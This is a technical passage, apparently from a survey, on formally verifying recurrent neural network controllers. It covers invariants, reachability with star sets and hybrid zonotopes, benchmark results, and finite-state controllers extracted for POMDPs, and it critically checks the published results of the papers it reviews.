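The second way starts from every pair in the model, including those that no run reaches, and computes where they could be after one step, two steps and so on. Suppose a memory value can start anywhere between 0 and 16, halves at each step, and must stay at or below 2. After three steps it is at most 2 wherever it started. Every run is therefore safe from step 3 onwards, and the first search has already covered the earlier steps. This works only if the effect of the starting point fades quickly enough.

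The table shows which verdicts each method can return for the two kinds of requirement. "Yes" means the method settles some but not all cases.

| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lasso search | no | no | no | yes |
| Inductive invariant | yes | no | no | yes |

An invariant refutes "eventually" by proving that no run ever reaches the target. The 2025 algorithm for "always" can also return "false" because it checks each step for violations.

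### An earlier use of invariants, without a control loop

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses invariants to avoid unrolling. The networks it verifies read a sequence of inputs, such as speech, and their outputs do not affect later inputs. The method replaces each memory unit with an ordinary input, adds one more input for the time t, and uses an invariant that depends on t to limit the values of the memory inputs. The resulting network has no memory and is only one neuron larger than the original, however long the sequence.

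Their worked example is a network with a single memory value. At each step the network adds the new input, which lies between −3 and 3, to this value and replaces a negative result with 0. The question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The memory is at most 3(t − 1) before step t, because it starts at 0 and grows by at most 3 per step. It is therefore at most 12 before step 5, so the output is at most 15 and cannot reach 16.

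The program generates such bounds from a template and uses an existing verifier, Marabou, to check that they are invariants. It then uses Marabou to check whether the output can violate the requirement under those bounds. If either check fails, it adjusts the bounds and tries again until it finds an answer or runs out of time. Jacoby and colleagues report that, on speaker-recognition networks, this was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

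The method can give an inconclusive answer when a bound is too loose. In the same example, 4(t − 1) is also a valid bound, but it allows a memory value of 16 before step 5, for which the verifier finds an output of 19. No real run produces that memory value, so the apparent violation only shows that the bound needs tightening. The method also limits each memory value to a separate interval, so it can allow combinations of values that never occur together.

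These proofs have a time limit too, although a longer limit doesn't make the network larger. The invariant in the example grows with t, so it cannot prove that the output stays below a fixed value forever. A proof for a cart-pole controller would also need an invariant that relates the memory to the position and speed of the cart and pole, because the controller's actions determine its later inputs.

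### Cart-pole results

Hosseini and colleagues trained three controllers: one with a single recurrent layer of 16 units, one with a single layer of 32, and one with two layers of 16. They searched at most nine steps deep, with the same time limit as for the lander. Bound propagation alone proved none of the requirements.

| Controller | 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | false, depth 2, 2.7 s | false, depth 1, 2.3 s | false, depth 1, 2.0 s | false, depth 1, 2.3 s |
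| 32 units | smallest invariant, depth 3, 41.3 s | timeout at depth 9 | stopped at depth 8, 7,571 s | timeout at depth 9 |
| Two layers of 16 | largest invariant, depth 1, 9.8 s | largest invariant, depth 1, 5.3 s | largest invariant, depth 1, 9.3 s | smallest invariant, depth 2, 11.7 s |

"Smallest" refers to the search from the initial pairs, and "largest" to the search from every pair in the model. According to the paper, the two-layer controller is guaranteed to keep the pole balanced indefinitely. It has as many hidden units as the 32-unit controller but was much easier to verify, so the number of units alone doesn't determine how hard a controller is to verify.

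These results are hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm. For the 32-unit controller, the smallest invariant depends on the starting states, the network and the physics, but not on the angle limit. An invariant that keeps the pole within 4.5 degrees also keeps it within 6, 9 and 18, so all four searches should have stopped at depth 3. Instead, two timed out and one continued to depth 8. The table marks invariants, and the entry at depth 8 has no mark, which suggests that the search found a violation there. But a pole that passes 9 degrees has also passed 4.5, which the 4.5-degree proof rules out.

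The two-layer controller raises a different problem. At depth 1, the printed algorithm accepts a largest invariant only if every state in the model meets the requirement. But the controller can observe cart positions up to 4.8 units from the centre, and the requirement allows only 1. The experiment may have used a smaller set of states than the paper describes, but then one would have to show separately that no run leaves that set. The 16-unit results are also inconsistent, because a run that violates the 18-degree limit at step 1 must also violate the 4.5-degree limit at step 1, not step 2.

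The method can in principle prove that a recurrent controller balances a pole forever. It is uncertain whether the method did so here until someone checks the implementation, which, according to the paper, will be released.

### Pendulum results

The pendulum starts in an uncertain position, and the controller observes the coordinates of its free end but not its speed. The free end must eventually reach a height of at least 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, where 1 is the top (about 32, 26, 18 and 8 degrees from upright, respectively). The pendulum doesn't have to stay there, so one that swings straight through the top also meets the requirement.

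One of the three controllers had 10 units, one had 20 units, and one had two layers of 10 units. The searches went at most 20 steps deep. Bound propagation alone settled none of the twelve cases, so all of them needed the exact solver. Each search for the 10-unit controller, which Hosseini and colleagues describe as the worst performer of the three, took less than 900 seconds. For the 20-unit controller, the search took 2,156 seconds for the lowest target and between 5,314 and 6,903 seconds for the others.

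The two-layer controller was the hardest to verify. The search for the lowest target stopped at depth 18 after 8,626 seconds, and the other three timed out at depth 20 with the verdict "unknown". On the cart-pole, verifying a controller with two layers of 16 units had taken less than 12 seconds per case, so the task and the requirement can matter more than network size.

Any refutation in these experiments depends on how the program searches for lassos, which are runs that eventually repeat. The pendulum has many possible starting positions, so the algorithm as printed could treat two different runs as one run that repeats. This problem doesn't affect positive verdicts, which come from checking that every run reaches the target within a fixed number of steps.

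### The approximation error is not in the proof

As with the lander, Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in both tasks with straight-line pieces. They call assuming a piecewise-linear system "insignificant", but their definitions, algorithms and experiments contain no term for the approximation error. The proofs therefore apply to the approximate pole and pendulum, and extending them to the simulated ones requires a further argument.

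Straight segments that join points on a sine curve w radians apart differ from the curve by at most w²/8, which is 0.00125 for segments 0.1 radians wide. Halving the width divides this bound by four but doubles the number of segments the solver has to choose among at every step. The cart-pole equations also multiply and divide such terms, so bounding the error in the next state takes more than bounding the error in each sine.

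For a fixed number of steps, fine enough pieces can in principle keep the total error below any chosen value. This is not enough for a proof with no time limit, because even a tiny error per step can add up over a long run. Suppose a cart at position 0.9 stays there in the model, while the real cart drifts toward the limit of 1 by 0.0001 per step. The set containing only 0.9 is an invariant of the model, but the real cart passes the limit after about a thousand steps.

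An invariant carries over to the real system if each step ends far enough inside the set that the approximation error cannot push the state out. A lasso is more fragile because it depends on an exact return to an earlier pair, which even the smallest error can prevent.

Adding a band of possible next states around the straight pieces, as suggested for the lander, would also work here if the band were as wide as the error. An invariant of this enlarged model would also hold for the true equations, but it would be harder to find because every next state in the band would have to stay inside the invariant set.

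## Computing every reachable state of two spring-coupled carts

Springs and dampers connect two carts, and a controller pushes on each to bring both to rest. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yuhao Zhang and Xiangru Xu compute all the positions and velocities that the simulated carts can have at each of the first few steps. Their method, a form of set propagation, represents all permitted starting states as one geometric shape, computes how the controller and the environment transform that shape, and checks whether the result touches an unsafe region. Each MILP search in the lander example dealt with one requirement, whereas a set of reachable states, once computed, can be compared with any number of unsafe regions.

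The result depends on the kind of shape used. Intervals form a box, which loses the relationships between variables. This is why, in the lunar-lander section, the upper bound on the small network's memory rose at every step even though the memory was always 0.

### Star sets

A star set keeps those connections. It describes each point x by how far one moves from a centre c along fixed directions v₁ to vₘ.

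x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d

The inequalities Cα ≤ d limit which combinations of coefficients α are allowed. The linear parts of a network are easy to follow because multiplying a star by a weight matrix changes only its center c and its directions, and cutting it along a plane only adds an inequality.

When a ReLU's input may have either sign, the method must split the star in two where the input is 0 and follow each part separately.

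On the small network, this gives the exact answer. The star expresses y₁ and y₂ in terms of the same inputs x₁ and x₂, so the method finds that y₁ − y₂ is never positive and that the memory stays at 0. But the input of the first ReLU can have either sign at every step, so the number of stars doubles each time. After ten steps there are 1,024 stars, and the memory is 0 in all of them.

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured this growth on a small speaker-recognition network. The test used 25 input sequences and let every value shift by up to 0.01. For one sequence, the exact method produced 3 stars at step 5, 34 at step 10, 377 at step 15 and 4,181 at step 20, and the computation time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. These counts are Fibonacci numbers, which grow by about 62% per step. Ten of the other sequences needed only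 one star at step 20. In the worst case, the number of stars can double for every hidden unit at every step.

The method can avoid the growth by replacing the bent line of a ReLU with the triangle from the MILP relaxation. It then keeps a single star, which is an over-approximation. For a network with two recurrent layers of 4 units, this version proved 21 of 25 cases at step 20 and took 509 seconds on average.

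The exact results contradict those of an earlier program by Jacoby and colleagues, which uses inductive invariants. That program had classified the small network as robust for all 25 sequences up to step 20, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of them at step 20. They also report that the program still classified all 25 as robust when they raised the permitted shift from 0.01 to 1. They don't identify the cause. A correct invariant cannot prove something false, so if the counterexamples are real, the fault must be in the program or its setup. The program's reported speed deserves some caution until the cause is known.

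In these tests, the network's outputs did not affect its later inputs, so the method could give each new input its own coefficients. In a closed loop, doing this could pair an action computed from one starting state with an environment state reached from another. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool for networks and control systems, explains that stars avoid this error if the environment's state and the controller's action share coefficients.

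### Many pieces in one description

Zhang and Xu use hybrid zonotopes, which can describe many separate pieces at once. A hybrid zonotope is the set of all points

x = c + Gᶜξᶜ + Gᵇξᵇ, where Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = d.

Each number in ξᶜ can take any value from −1 to 1, and each number in ξᵇ is either −1 or 1. Starting from the centre c, each number moves the point along its own direction, given by a column of Gᶜ or Gᵇ. The equation on the right rules out some combinations of these numbers.

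For example, a set on the number line might have c = 0, a slider with weight 1, a switch with weight 3 and no equation. Then x lies between 2 and 4 when the switch is at 1, and between −4 and −2 when it is at −1, so a single description covers two separate intervals. With n switches, a description can cover up to 2ⁿ pieces. Thirteen switches have 8,192 settings, which is enough for all 4,181 stars in the speaker-recognition example.

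A switch serves the same purpose as the δ variable in the MILP, so only undecided ReLUs, whose inputs may have either sign, need one. Each undecided ReLU adds one switch, four sliders and three equations to the description.

This makes the set compact to store, but checking whether a hybrid zonotope touches an unsafe region still requires a solver to search for a combination of settings that produces a point in that region. This search is a MILP, with the switches as its whole-number variables. Zhang and Xu have to solve one for every step after the first.

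### Tying the memory to the observation

A recurrent layer computes its new hidden state from its previous hidden state and the current output of the layer below. In a deterministic loop that starts with an empty memory, the starting state of the environment determines both. Representing them as two separate sets would lose this connection, as intervals do.

Suppose the starting state s lies between 0 and 1, the memory equals s, and the current input equals 1 − s. The memory and input always sum to 1, but tracking their ranges separately would allow any sum from 0 to 2.

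Zhang and Xu avoid this by giving both sets the same sliders and switches. In the example, one slider ξ describes the memory as 0.5 + 0.5ξ and the input as 0.5 − 0.5ξ. When the layer adds them, ξ cancels and the sum is exactly 1. This also works for larger networks because the description of each later hidden state contains all the equations defining the earlier ones. They prove that the resulting pairs of hidden states are exactly those that occur.

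The method does not unroll the network, but it keeps a switch for every undecided ReLU since the start of the run, so a longer run still requires a larger search. The recursive MILP for the lander keeps its earlier variables in much the same way.

The method uses the range of each ReLU's input to decide which ReLUs need a switch. Computing the exact range would take two MILPs per ReLU, so Zhang and Xu use quick linear bounds instead. If these are too wide, some ReLUs get a switch they don't need, but the reachable set remains exact.

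### Choosing which units to relax

When there are too many undecided ReLUs, the method can give some of them the triangle and no switch. The user sets the number of switches, and the method keeps them for the units with the highest score. If a unit's input lies between a negative number a and a positive number b, its score is

−ab/2.

This is the area of the triangle with corners (a, 0), (0, 0) and (b, b), which has base −a and height b. A unit with inputs between −1 and 1 scores 0.5, while one with inputs between −0.1 and 2 scores only 0.1, because it acts almost like a linear unit. Zhang and Xu compare scores across all layers and time steps, whereas most earlier methods ranked units one layer at a time. Each additional switch shrinks the computed set or leaves it unchanged, and the set is exact once every undecided ReLU has a switch.

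The score measures the error at the unit but not its later effect. A small triangle at an early step can do more harm than a large one at a unit that barely affects the action, because the memory can amplify the early error, as it did in the small network with a weight of 2. CLIPPER, the search method described in the lunar-lander section, estimates how much each split changes the final bound, which seems the better measure for a network with memory. Zhang and Xu call their score a heuristic and say the method would work with other rankings.

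### Forward and backward

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes forward from backward reachability analysis. A forward reachable set contains the states a system can reach from a given starting set, and a backward reachable set contains the states from which it can reach a given target.

Zhang and Xu compute the forward and backward sets from the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is a starting state and xₜ is the state it leads to at step t. The forward set contains every xₜ paired with a permitted start, and the backward set contains every x₁ paired with a state in the target. For example, if every start s between 0 and 1 leads to 2s, and the target is the unsafe region above 1.5, the backward set contains the starts above 0.75.

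For a safety proof, they recommend the forward direction because it can begin with the permitted starting states. These usually fill only a small part of the state space, and a smaller set leaves fewer ReLUs undecided. The backward direction is more useful after a proof has failed, because it finds every starting state that leads to the failure. An engineer could then exclude those states or retrain the controller on them.

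Zhang and Xu assume that all of the controller's hidden values are 0 at the start of a run. These values are usually no longer 0 in the middle of a run, so the backward set can't be used as a list of states to avoid during operation. Such a list would have to contain pairs of environment state and hidden state, which for the two carts means 16 numbers per entry instead of four.

### The experiment

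The state of the system consists of each cart's position and velocity. The first cart starts between −1.5 and −1, the second between 0.5 and 1, and both start with velocities between 0.25 and 0.5. Zhang and Xu designed a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step and trained an RNN with 8 memory units to imitate it. They trained a second RNN, with 4 memory units, to imitate the carts, and connected the two RNNs in a loop.

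Each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the starting state counts as step 1, so the sets computed up to step 5 cover 0.4 seconds of motion. The number of undecided ReLUs was 3 at step 2, 5 at step 3, 6 at step 4 and 9 at step 5. These counts must be cumulative, because a limit of 9 switches made every set exact. Nine switches have 512 combinations, which is very few for a modern solver. The 12 memory units produce 48 ReLUs over the four transitions, so the quick bounds had already decided most of them. With a limit of two switches, the sets were larger and contained the exact ones, as expected.

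Zhang and Xu also chose an unsafe region around the centre of the track and computed the starting states that lead there by step 5. They found some, so this part of the experiment shows how to trace a failure and doesn't prove the carts safe. The paper gives no running times to compare with those for the lander.

The controller had little need for memory in this task because, unlike the lander's controller, it observes velocities as well as positions. The loop is also deterministic. A disturbance such as wind would require its own sliders at every step.

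### What the learned carts do to the guarantee

The computation is exact for the two networks, but the paper gives no bound on the difference between the 4-unit network and the carts it imitates. A proof that the networks avoid some region would therefore not guarantee that the carts avoid it, even if the 4-unit network had a low error on test data.

Given a bound on the model's error, one could enlarge the reachable set at every step, as suggested for the lander. But even stating such a bound is awkward for a recurrent model, because its predictions depend on a hidden state that has no counterpart in the real carts.

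To reach the unsafe region by step 5, the first cart has to cover at least 0.9 units in 0.4 seconds, an average of 2.25 units per second, though it starts at no more than 0.5 units per second and arrives at no more than 0.12. Strong enough forces could do this, but the paper doesn't give the masses, the spring constants or the limits on the forces, so the reader cannot tell whether real carts could move this way or whether the network has learned the wrong physics.

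The printed definitions make the second explanation more plausible. In them, the cart network receives only the two forces as input and its memory starts at 0, so its first prediction depends on the starting positions and velocities only through the forces. Four numbers describe the start and only two describe the forces, so some different starts must produce the same forces, and the network then predicts the same next state for all of them. Real carts that start half a unit apart would not be in the same place a tenth of a second later. The printed equations also pass the predicted state through a ReLU, which can't output the negative velocity in the unsafe region. The actual program probably doesn't apply this ReLU, and it may also give the network more information about the starting state.

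A learned model was not necessary for these carts, because their equations are linear and a hybrid zonotope can follow a linear rule exactly without any switches. Using the true equations would have removed the cart network's error and left only the controller's 8 units to produce undecided ReLUs. A learned model makes more sense where nobody has good equations, but its error is also hardest to bound there.

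### LSTMs, state-space models and transformers

Stars and hybrid zonotopes can represent a ReLU network exactly, because the network is piecewise linear. LSTMs and GRUs, two widely used kinds of recurrent network, update their memory with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a stored value to set how much of it remains. Because the gate and the value both vary, their product is not piecewise linear, so the verifier has to enclose it in a larger shape.

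In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues do this for an LSTM and a GRU that classify images of handwritten digits. Their tool uses sparse stars, a version of star sets that takes less computer memory. For some images, it proved that small changes to the input over two time steps leave the classification unchanged. Neither network interacted with an environment. The tool's closed-loop analysis of temporal requirements assumes a feedforward controller and a linear environment, and the paper leaves such requirements for recurrent networks to future work.

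The StarV paper's list of supported networks does not include state-space models or transformers. A basic state-space model updates its memory by a fixed linear rule. A star could represent the result exactly, so only the model's other layers would cause splits. In some newer versions, the rule depends on the input, which introduces products like those in an LSTM. A transformer stores a representation of each earlier observation and computes a weighted average of these representations, with weights that depend on the observations. A verifier would have to enclose the products of weights and representations too, and the set would gain dimensions at every step until the transformer's window was full.

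### How far controllers without memory get

An annual competition shows what set propagation can do when the controller has no memory. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmark problems and the results of four tools, all run on the same server. Every benchmark uses feedforward networks with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows a selection.

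| Task | Hidden layers | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 5 layers of 20 | 50 | four tools proved it, in 0.1–3.2 s |
| Steering a simple car model to a target | 1 layer of 500 | 50 | three tools proved it, in 7–11 s |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 50 | two tools proved it, in 33 s and 3,466 s |
| Docking a spacecraft within a speed limit | 2 layers of 256 | 40 | no tool settled it |

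The quadrotor has 12 state variables and its controller has three times as many hidden units as the lander's, yet two tools covered 50 steps, compared with 10 for the lander. Memory alone does not explain the difference, because the competition tools over-approximate, while the lander's method is exact. Many of the starting sets are also narrow, such as the car model's, which lies within a square with sides of 0.05.

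Long runs remain difficult even without memory. In the competition's cart-pole task, the controller observes positions and speeds, and the pole must be almost motionless between the eighth and the tenth second. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a run takes about 500 control steps. Only the tool CORA produced a proof, in 227 seconds, and only for a starting set shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the over-approximation worse. They also report that the tools settled essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, though one tool had become several times faster on some.

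Training made a larger difference on a task in which a robot drives around an obstacle. The benchmark includes two controllers of the same size, one trained in the usual way and the other on whole sets of states at a time. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second. Similar training might make recurrent controllers easier to verify, but the competition doesn't test this.

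One benchmark does include a simple memory. VerticalCAS, which warns pilots of a collision, remembers which of nine instructions it gave one second earlier. It has nine small networks, one for each previous instruction, and the memory only determines which network computes the next instruction. Three tools each settled every case they tried in less than 0.4 seconds, over at most ten steps. These cases simplified the problem by fixing how the pilot responds to each instruction, whereas the full benchmark allows a choice of accelerations. Because the memory has only nine possible values, a verifier can check them one at a time, which it cannot do with the continuous hidden state of an RNN.

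## Replacing a network's memory with a finite-state controller

An engineer can avoid analyzing a recurrent network's continuous hidden state by training the network, building a small controller that imitates it with a few memory nodes, and verifying that controller instead. Verification requires a POMDP with finitely many states and known probabilities, and it gives the probability that the controller succeeds over runs of any length. The method also works for LSTMs, whose gates are difficult to handle with star sets, because verification doesn't use the network's equations.

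### Why checking a controller is easier than finding one

A finite-state controller consists of a set of nodes, a starting node and two tables. For each pair of node and observation, one table gives the probability of each action and the other the probability of each next node.

Finding the best controller is hard partly because more memory can always help. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) notes that an optimal policy for a POMDP may need infinite memory. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors, and a pit is equally likely to be behind either one. At each step a sensor indicates which door is safe, with 60% accuracy, and the robot can wait any number of steps before choosing. It only has to remember how many more times the sensor has indicated one door than the other. If it waits for a lead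 of 10, it picks the safe door with probability 0.983 and needs 19 nodes, one for each lead it can have while still waiting. A lead of 20 raises the probability to 0.9997 and needs 39 nodes, and for any number of nodes there is a larger controller that does better.

Limiting the number of nodes still leaves an enormous number of controllers to search. With 10 nodes, 20 observations and 4 actions, a controller that never randomizes has 200 combinations of node and observation. For each one, it picks one of 4 actions and one of 10 next nodes, so there are 40²⁰⁰ possible controllers, or about 10³²⁰. Solvers that work with beliefs instead of nodes have a similar problem, because the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

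Checking one given controller is much easier because it leaves no decisions open. Together, the POMDP and the controller form a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with known probabilities. Each state of the chain is a pair (s, n) of a POMDP state and a memory node. The probability of moving from one pair to another is

P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a),

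where z is the observation in state s, δ gives the probability of each action, T is the POMDP's own transition probability and η gives the probability of each next node.

A POMDP with 1,000 states and a controller with 10 nodes therefore form a chain with at most 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 states. The probability v(s, n) of eventually reaching the goal from a pair satisfies one linear equation:

v(s, n) = Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) · v(s′, n′).

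The sum runs over all possible next pairs. The value v is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the goal cannot be reached. If each of 4 actions can lead to 5 states and the memory update is not random, each equation has at most 20 terms on the right, so the whole system has at most 200,000 terms. An eleventh node would add at most 1,000 equations. Longer runs add no equations, because the existing ones already cover runs of every length. In the lander's proofs, by contrast, each additional step made the search larger.

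### Turning hidden states into nodes

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extract such a controller from an LSTM. Carr and colleagues extended the method in their 2021 journal paper. To create training data, they first assume that the agent can see the true state, which makes a good policy easy to compute. They then record what an agent following this policy would observe and do. The LSTM learns to predict the recorded actions from the observations and earlier actions alone.

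They next insert a small network called a quantized bottleneck. Its encoder compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, and its decoder rebuilds an approximate hidden state from the rounded numbers. With B = 3, for example, the compressed values (0.9, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1, −0.3) both become (1, 0, 0), so the controller treats the histories that produced them as the same.

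There are 3ᴮ possible codes, which is 27 for B = 3 and 6,561 for B = 8. Carr and colleagues run the modified network in the POMDP and keep only the codes that occur, which become the memory nodes. At each step they record the current code, the action, the next observation and the next code, and use these records to fill the table of memory updates. They fill the table of actions by querying the network's output for each node and observation.

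Rounding may merge two histories that call for different actions, and the controller then makes mistakes that the original network would not. The proof is still correct because the Markov chain includes the controller with all its mistakes, but the mistakes lower the probability of success that the proof establishes.

### What happens when verification fails

The model checker, the program that analyses the Markov chain, computes the probability of success for every pair of state and node. If the controller does not meet the requirement, the pairs with low probabilities show where it goes wrong. Carr and colleagues call these pairs critical and use them to decide whether to give the network more training data or the controller more nodes.

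The decision depends on how random the controller's actions are at the critical pairs. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σₐ μ(a) log μ(a),

where μ(a) is the probability of action a and the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. With four actions, H is 1 if each has a probability of 25%, and about 0.12 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. A high average suggests that the network is guessing because it has seen too few similar situations, so it gets more training data. A low average means that the controller chooses firmly but wrongly, perhaps because one node stands for histories that need different actions. In that case the method allows more nodes. (The outline in the 2020 paper has the two cases reversed, but its detailed description agrees with the journal paper.)

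Both papers illustrate this with three starting states that look the same and are equally likely. A one-node controller that always chooses "up" reaches the goal from only one of them, so its probability of success is 1/3, below the required 0.9. The model checker reports the other two states as critical. The controller always makes the same choice there, so the entropy of its choices is 0. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the method adds a node. The new controller alternates between "up" and "down" and meets the requirement.

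When the network needs more data, Carr and colleagues start new runs at the critical states and adjust the policy that generates the data. That policy can see the true state but the network cannot, so the policy may demonstrate actions that are right in one state and disastrous in another that looks the same. They therefore use a linear program to choose action probabilities that maximize the lowest chance of success among states with the same observation. Suppose "left" succeeds with probability 0.9 from state A and 0.3 from state B, while "right" succeeds with probability 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. Choosing each action half the time gives a 0.55 chance of success from both states, and any other mixture lowers the chance from one of them.

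The procedure may never find a satisfactory controller, so it is incomplete. It is sound because a controller passes only if the model checker confirms that it meets the requirement.

### Results on grids and rock sampling

In the largest test, an agent crosses a square grid to a target while avoiding fixed obstacles and one that moves randomly, which it sees only when nearby. The table compares the extracted controllers with PRISM-POMDP, a solver that works on the POMDP directly. Both ran with 12 GB of memory and a time limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

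| Grid | Listed states | PRISM-POMDP | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.93 in 1,035 s | 0.92 in 160 s |
| 5 × 5 | 2,725 | out of memory | 0.95 in 312 s |
| 10 × 10 | 49,060 | out of memory | 0.85 in 2,561 s |
| 20 × 20 | 798,040 | out of memory | 0.98 in 8,173 s |
| 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | 0.97 in 61,350 s |
| 40 × 40 | not given | out of memory | out of time |

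The decimals are probabilities of reaching the target without a collision, so the controller provably fails in 15% of runs on the 10 × 10 grid. The 2020 paper gives 0.90 for the same grid and running time, and neither paper explains the difference. The state counts are also uncertain. The journal paper says that a grid of side c has c⁴ states, which is 810,000 for the 30 × 30 grid, but its results list about five times as many.

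Verification took little time on the small grids. On the 5 × 5 grid, it took 2.2 of the 312 seconds, while training took 206 and extracting the controllers took 80. On the 40 × 40 grid, building and checking the Markov chain used up the time limit.

For grids of 20 × 20 and larger, Carr and colleagues trained the network on data from a 10 × 10 grid, because the agent's observations have the same form on both. This shortcut can produce a worse controller, but the proof remains valid because it uses the full grid.

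Few nodes were enough for these tasks. The controllers listed in the 2020 paper had 2 to 16 nodes, and in the journal paper the benefit of extra nodes mostly levelled off between 6 and 8. On larger problems, learning the memory also worked better than designing it by hand. In one task, an agent starts at an unknown place in a 25 × 25 grid and recognizes only the goal. A handcrafted controller with 24 nodes had an expected cost of 531, compared with 35 for an extracted controller with 16 nodes.

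The method can also handle requirements about endless behaviour. In another task, the agent must travel back and forth between two places forever without hitting an obstacle, even though it sometimes slips sideways. A small automaton tracks which part of the requirement the agent has met, and the model checker adds the automaton's state to each pair. On a 20 × 20 grid, the extracted controller meets this requirement with probability 0.99.

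Results were weaker on RockSample, in which a simulated Mars rover earns rewards for drilling good rocks and can first check a rock with a noisy sensor. An agent that sees the true state never needs to check, so the training data contained no checks. Carr and colleagues had to force the agent to check the nearest rock occasionally. On a version with 801 states, their controller earned 15.0, while the planning tool SolvePOMDP earned 19.2.

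Both papers describe the extracted controllers as within 2% of the optimum, but this doesn't hold for all their benchmarks. On the 5 × 5 version of the grid with an unknown starting place, for example, the controller's expected cost is 5.91, about 9% more than the 5.42 that SolvePOMDP achieved.

### Planning against the worst model in a set

Solving the Markov chain's equations requires exact probabilities, which engineers seldom have. A robust POMDP replaces each probability with an interval, such as the 0.5 to 0.8 range in the first section. The aim is to find a controller that performs well even with the least favourable probabilities in those intervals.

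In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (2024), Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues alternate between improving a controller and looking for the model that is worst for it. They start with any POMDP in the set, compute a reasonable policy for it and train a recurrent network to imitate that policy. They then cluster similar hidden states, and each cluster becomes a memory node. The standard clustering algorithm k-means++ worked better overall than the quantized bottleneck.

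Galesloot and colleagues next evaluate the controller against the whole set. If an action leads to a remaining cost of 10 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and to a cost of 2 otherwise, they assume the worst case, 0.8, which gives an expected cost of 8.4. They repeat this calculation for every pair of state and controller node until the values settle. They then use a linear program to find a single POMDP that is particularly bad for this controller, and continue training the network on it. After the last round, they keep the controller with the lowest worst-case cost.

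The evaluation may overestimate the cost but never underestimates it. It chooses the probabilities separately for each memory node, so it may treat an approaching aircraft as more likely to turn when the controller is in node 3 than in node 4, even though a real aircraft cannot observe the node. The linear program avoids this overestimate by using the same probabilities for every node.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with up to about 13,000 states, using controllers with at most nine nodes. In the aircraft task, the agent must avoid a collision although the pilot's responsiveness and the other aircraft's tendency to change direction are known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The method's median worst-case cost over 20 runs was 103.3. An existing solver based on sequential convex programming reached 116.0 with three nodes and 116.6 with nine. No controller can do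 better than 94.2, the worst-case cost for an agent that always sees the true state.

In a task about intercepting another agent, the existing solver did better than Galesloot and colleagues' method when its controller had three nodes. The solver needs the number of nodes in advance, and its results got worse with more nodes, possibly because the larger optimization problem has more poor solutions where it can get stuck. The results of Galesloot and colleagues' method hardly changed when they allowed more nodes than necessary. However, they say that how best to extract a controller is an open problem, and that a faulty extraction can also lead to an uninformative choice of worst-case model.

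### Lexpop

The methods above train their networks to imitate a policy that a planner computes from the model. Imitation limits what the networks can learn, as the missing checks in RockSample show. Hudák and colleagues replaced it with deep reinforcement learning, where the network learns by trial and error in a fast simulation of the POMDP. Their system, Lexpop, trains a network with an LSTM layer of size 32, extracts a controller from it, and uses a model checker to compute the controller's exact value.

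Lexpop treats the trained network as a black box and uses only a record of about a million observations and actions. One way to extract a controller from this record is to use Alergia, an existing algorithm that arranges the recorded histories in a tree. It merges two nodes if the actions that follow them do not differ significantly. The number of nodes left after merging depends on the data, and the user can't easily control it.

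Hudák and colleagues also developed their own extraction method, which trains a second network to predict the recorded actions. Between steps, this network carries only the identity of its current node, one of N, where the user sets N. Abrupt switches between nodes would give the training algorithm no gradient, so during training the network carries a blend of nodes that gradually sharpens towards a single one. To build the controller, the program feeds every combination of node and observation into the trained network and records the probabilities of the actions and next nodes.

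The table shows results for controllers from this second method, averaged over the middle half of ten runs. The solver SAYNT combines a search through beliefs with a search through controllers. Higher values are better, and those between 0 and 1 are probabilities of success.

| Task | States | SAYNT | Lexpop | Lexpop's nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.54 | 3 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.70 | 3 |
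| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.71 | 3 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 3 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 3 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 3 |

SAYNT had 30 minutes per task, while Lexpop took about 23 minutes for training and 2 to 8 for extraction. SAYNT did better on the two smallest models, where it could make full use of the probabilities it was given. On the large ones it had too many beliefs to explore and relied mainly on a policy without memory. For the drone task, a three-node controller gives a Markov chain of at most 1.56 million states. Hudák and colleagues were unable to run the program by Carr and colleagues, so nobody has compared the two groups' methods directly.

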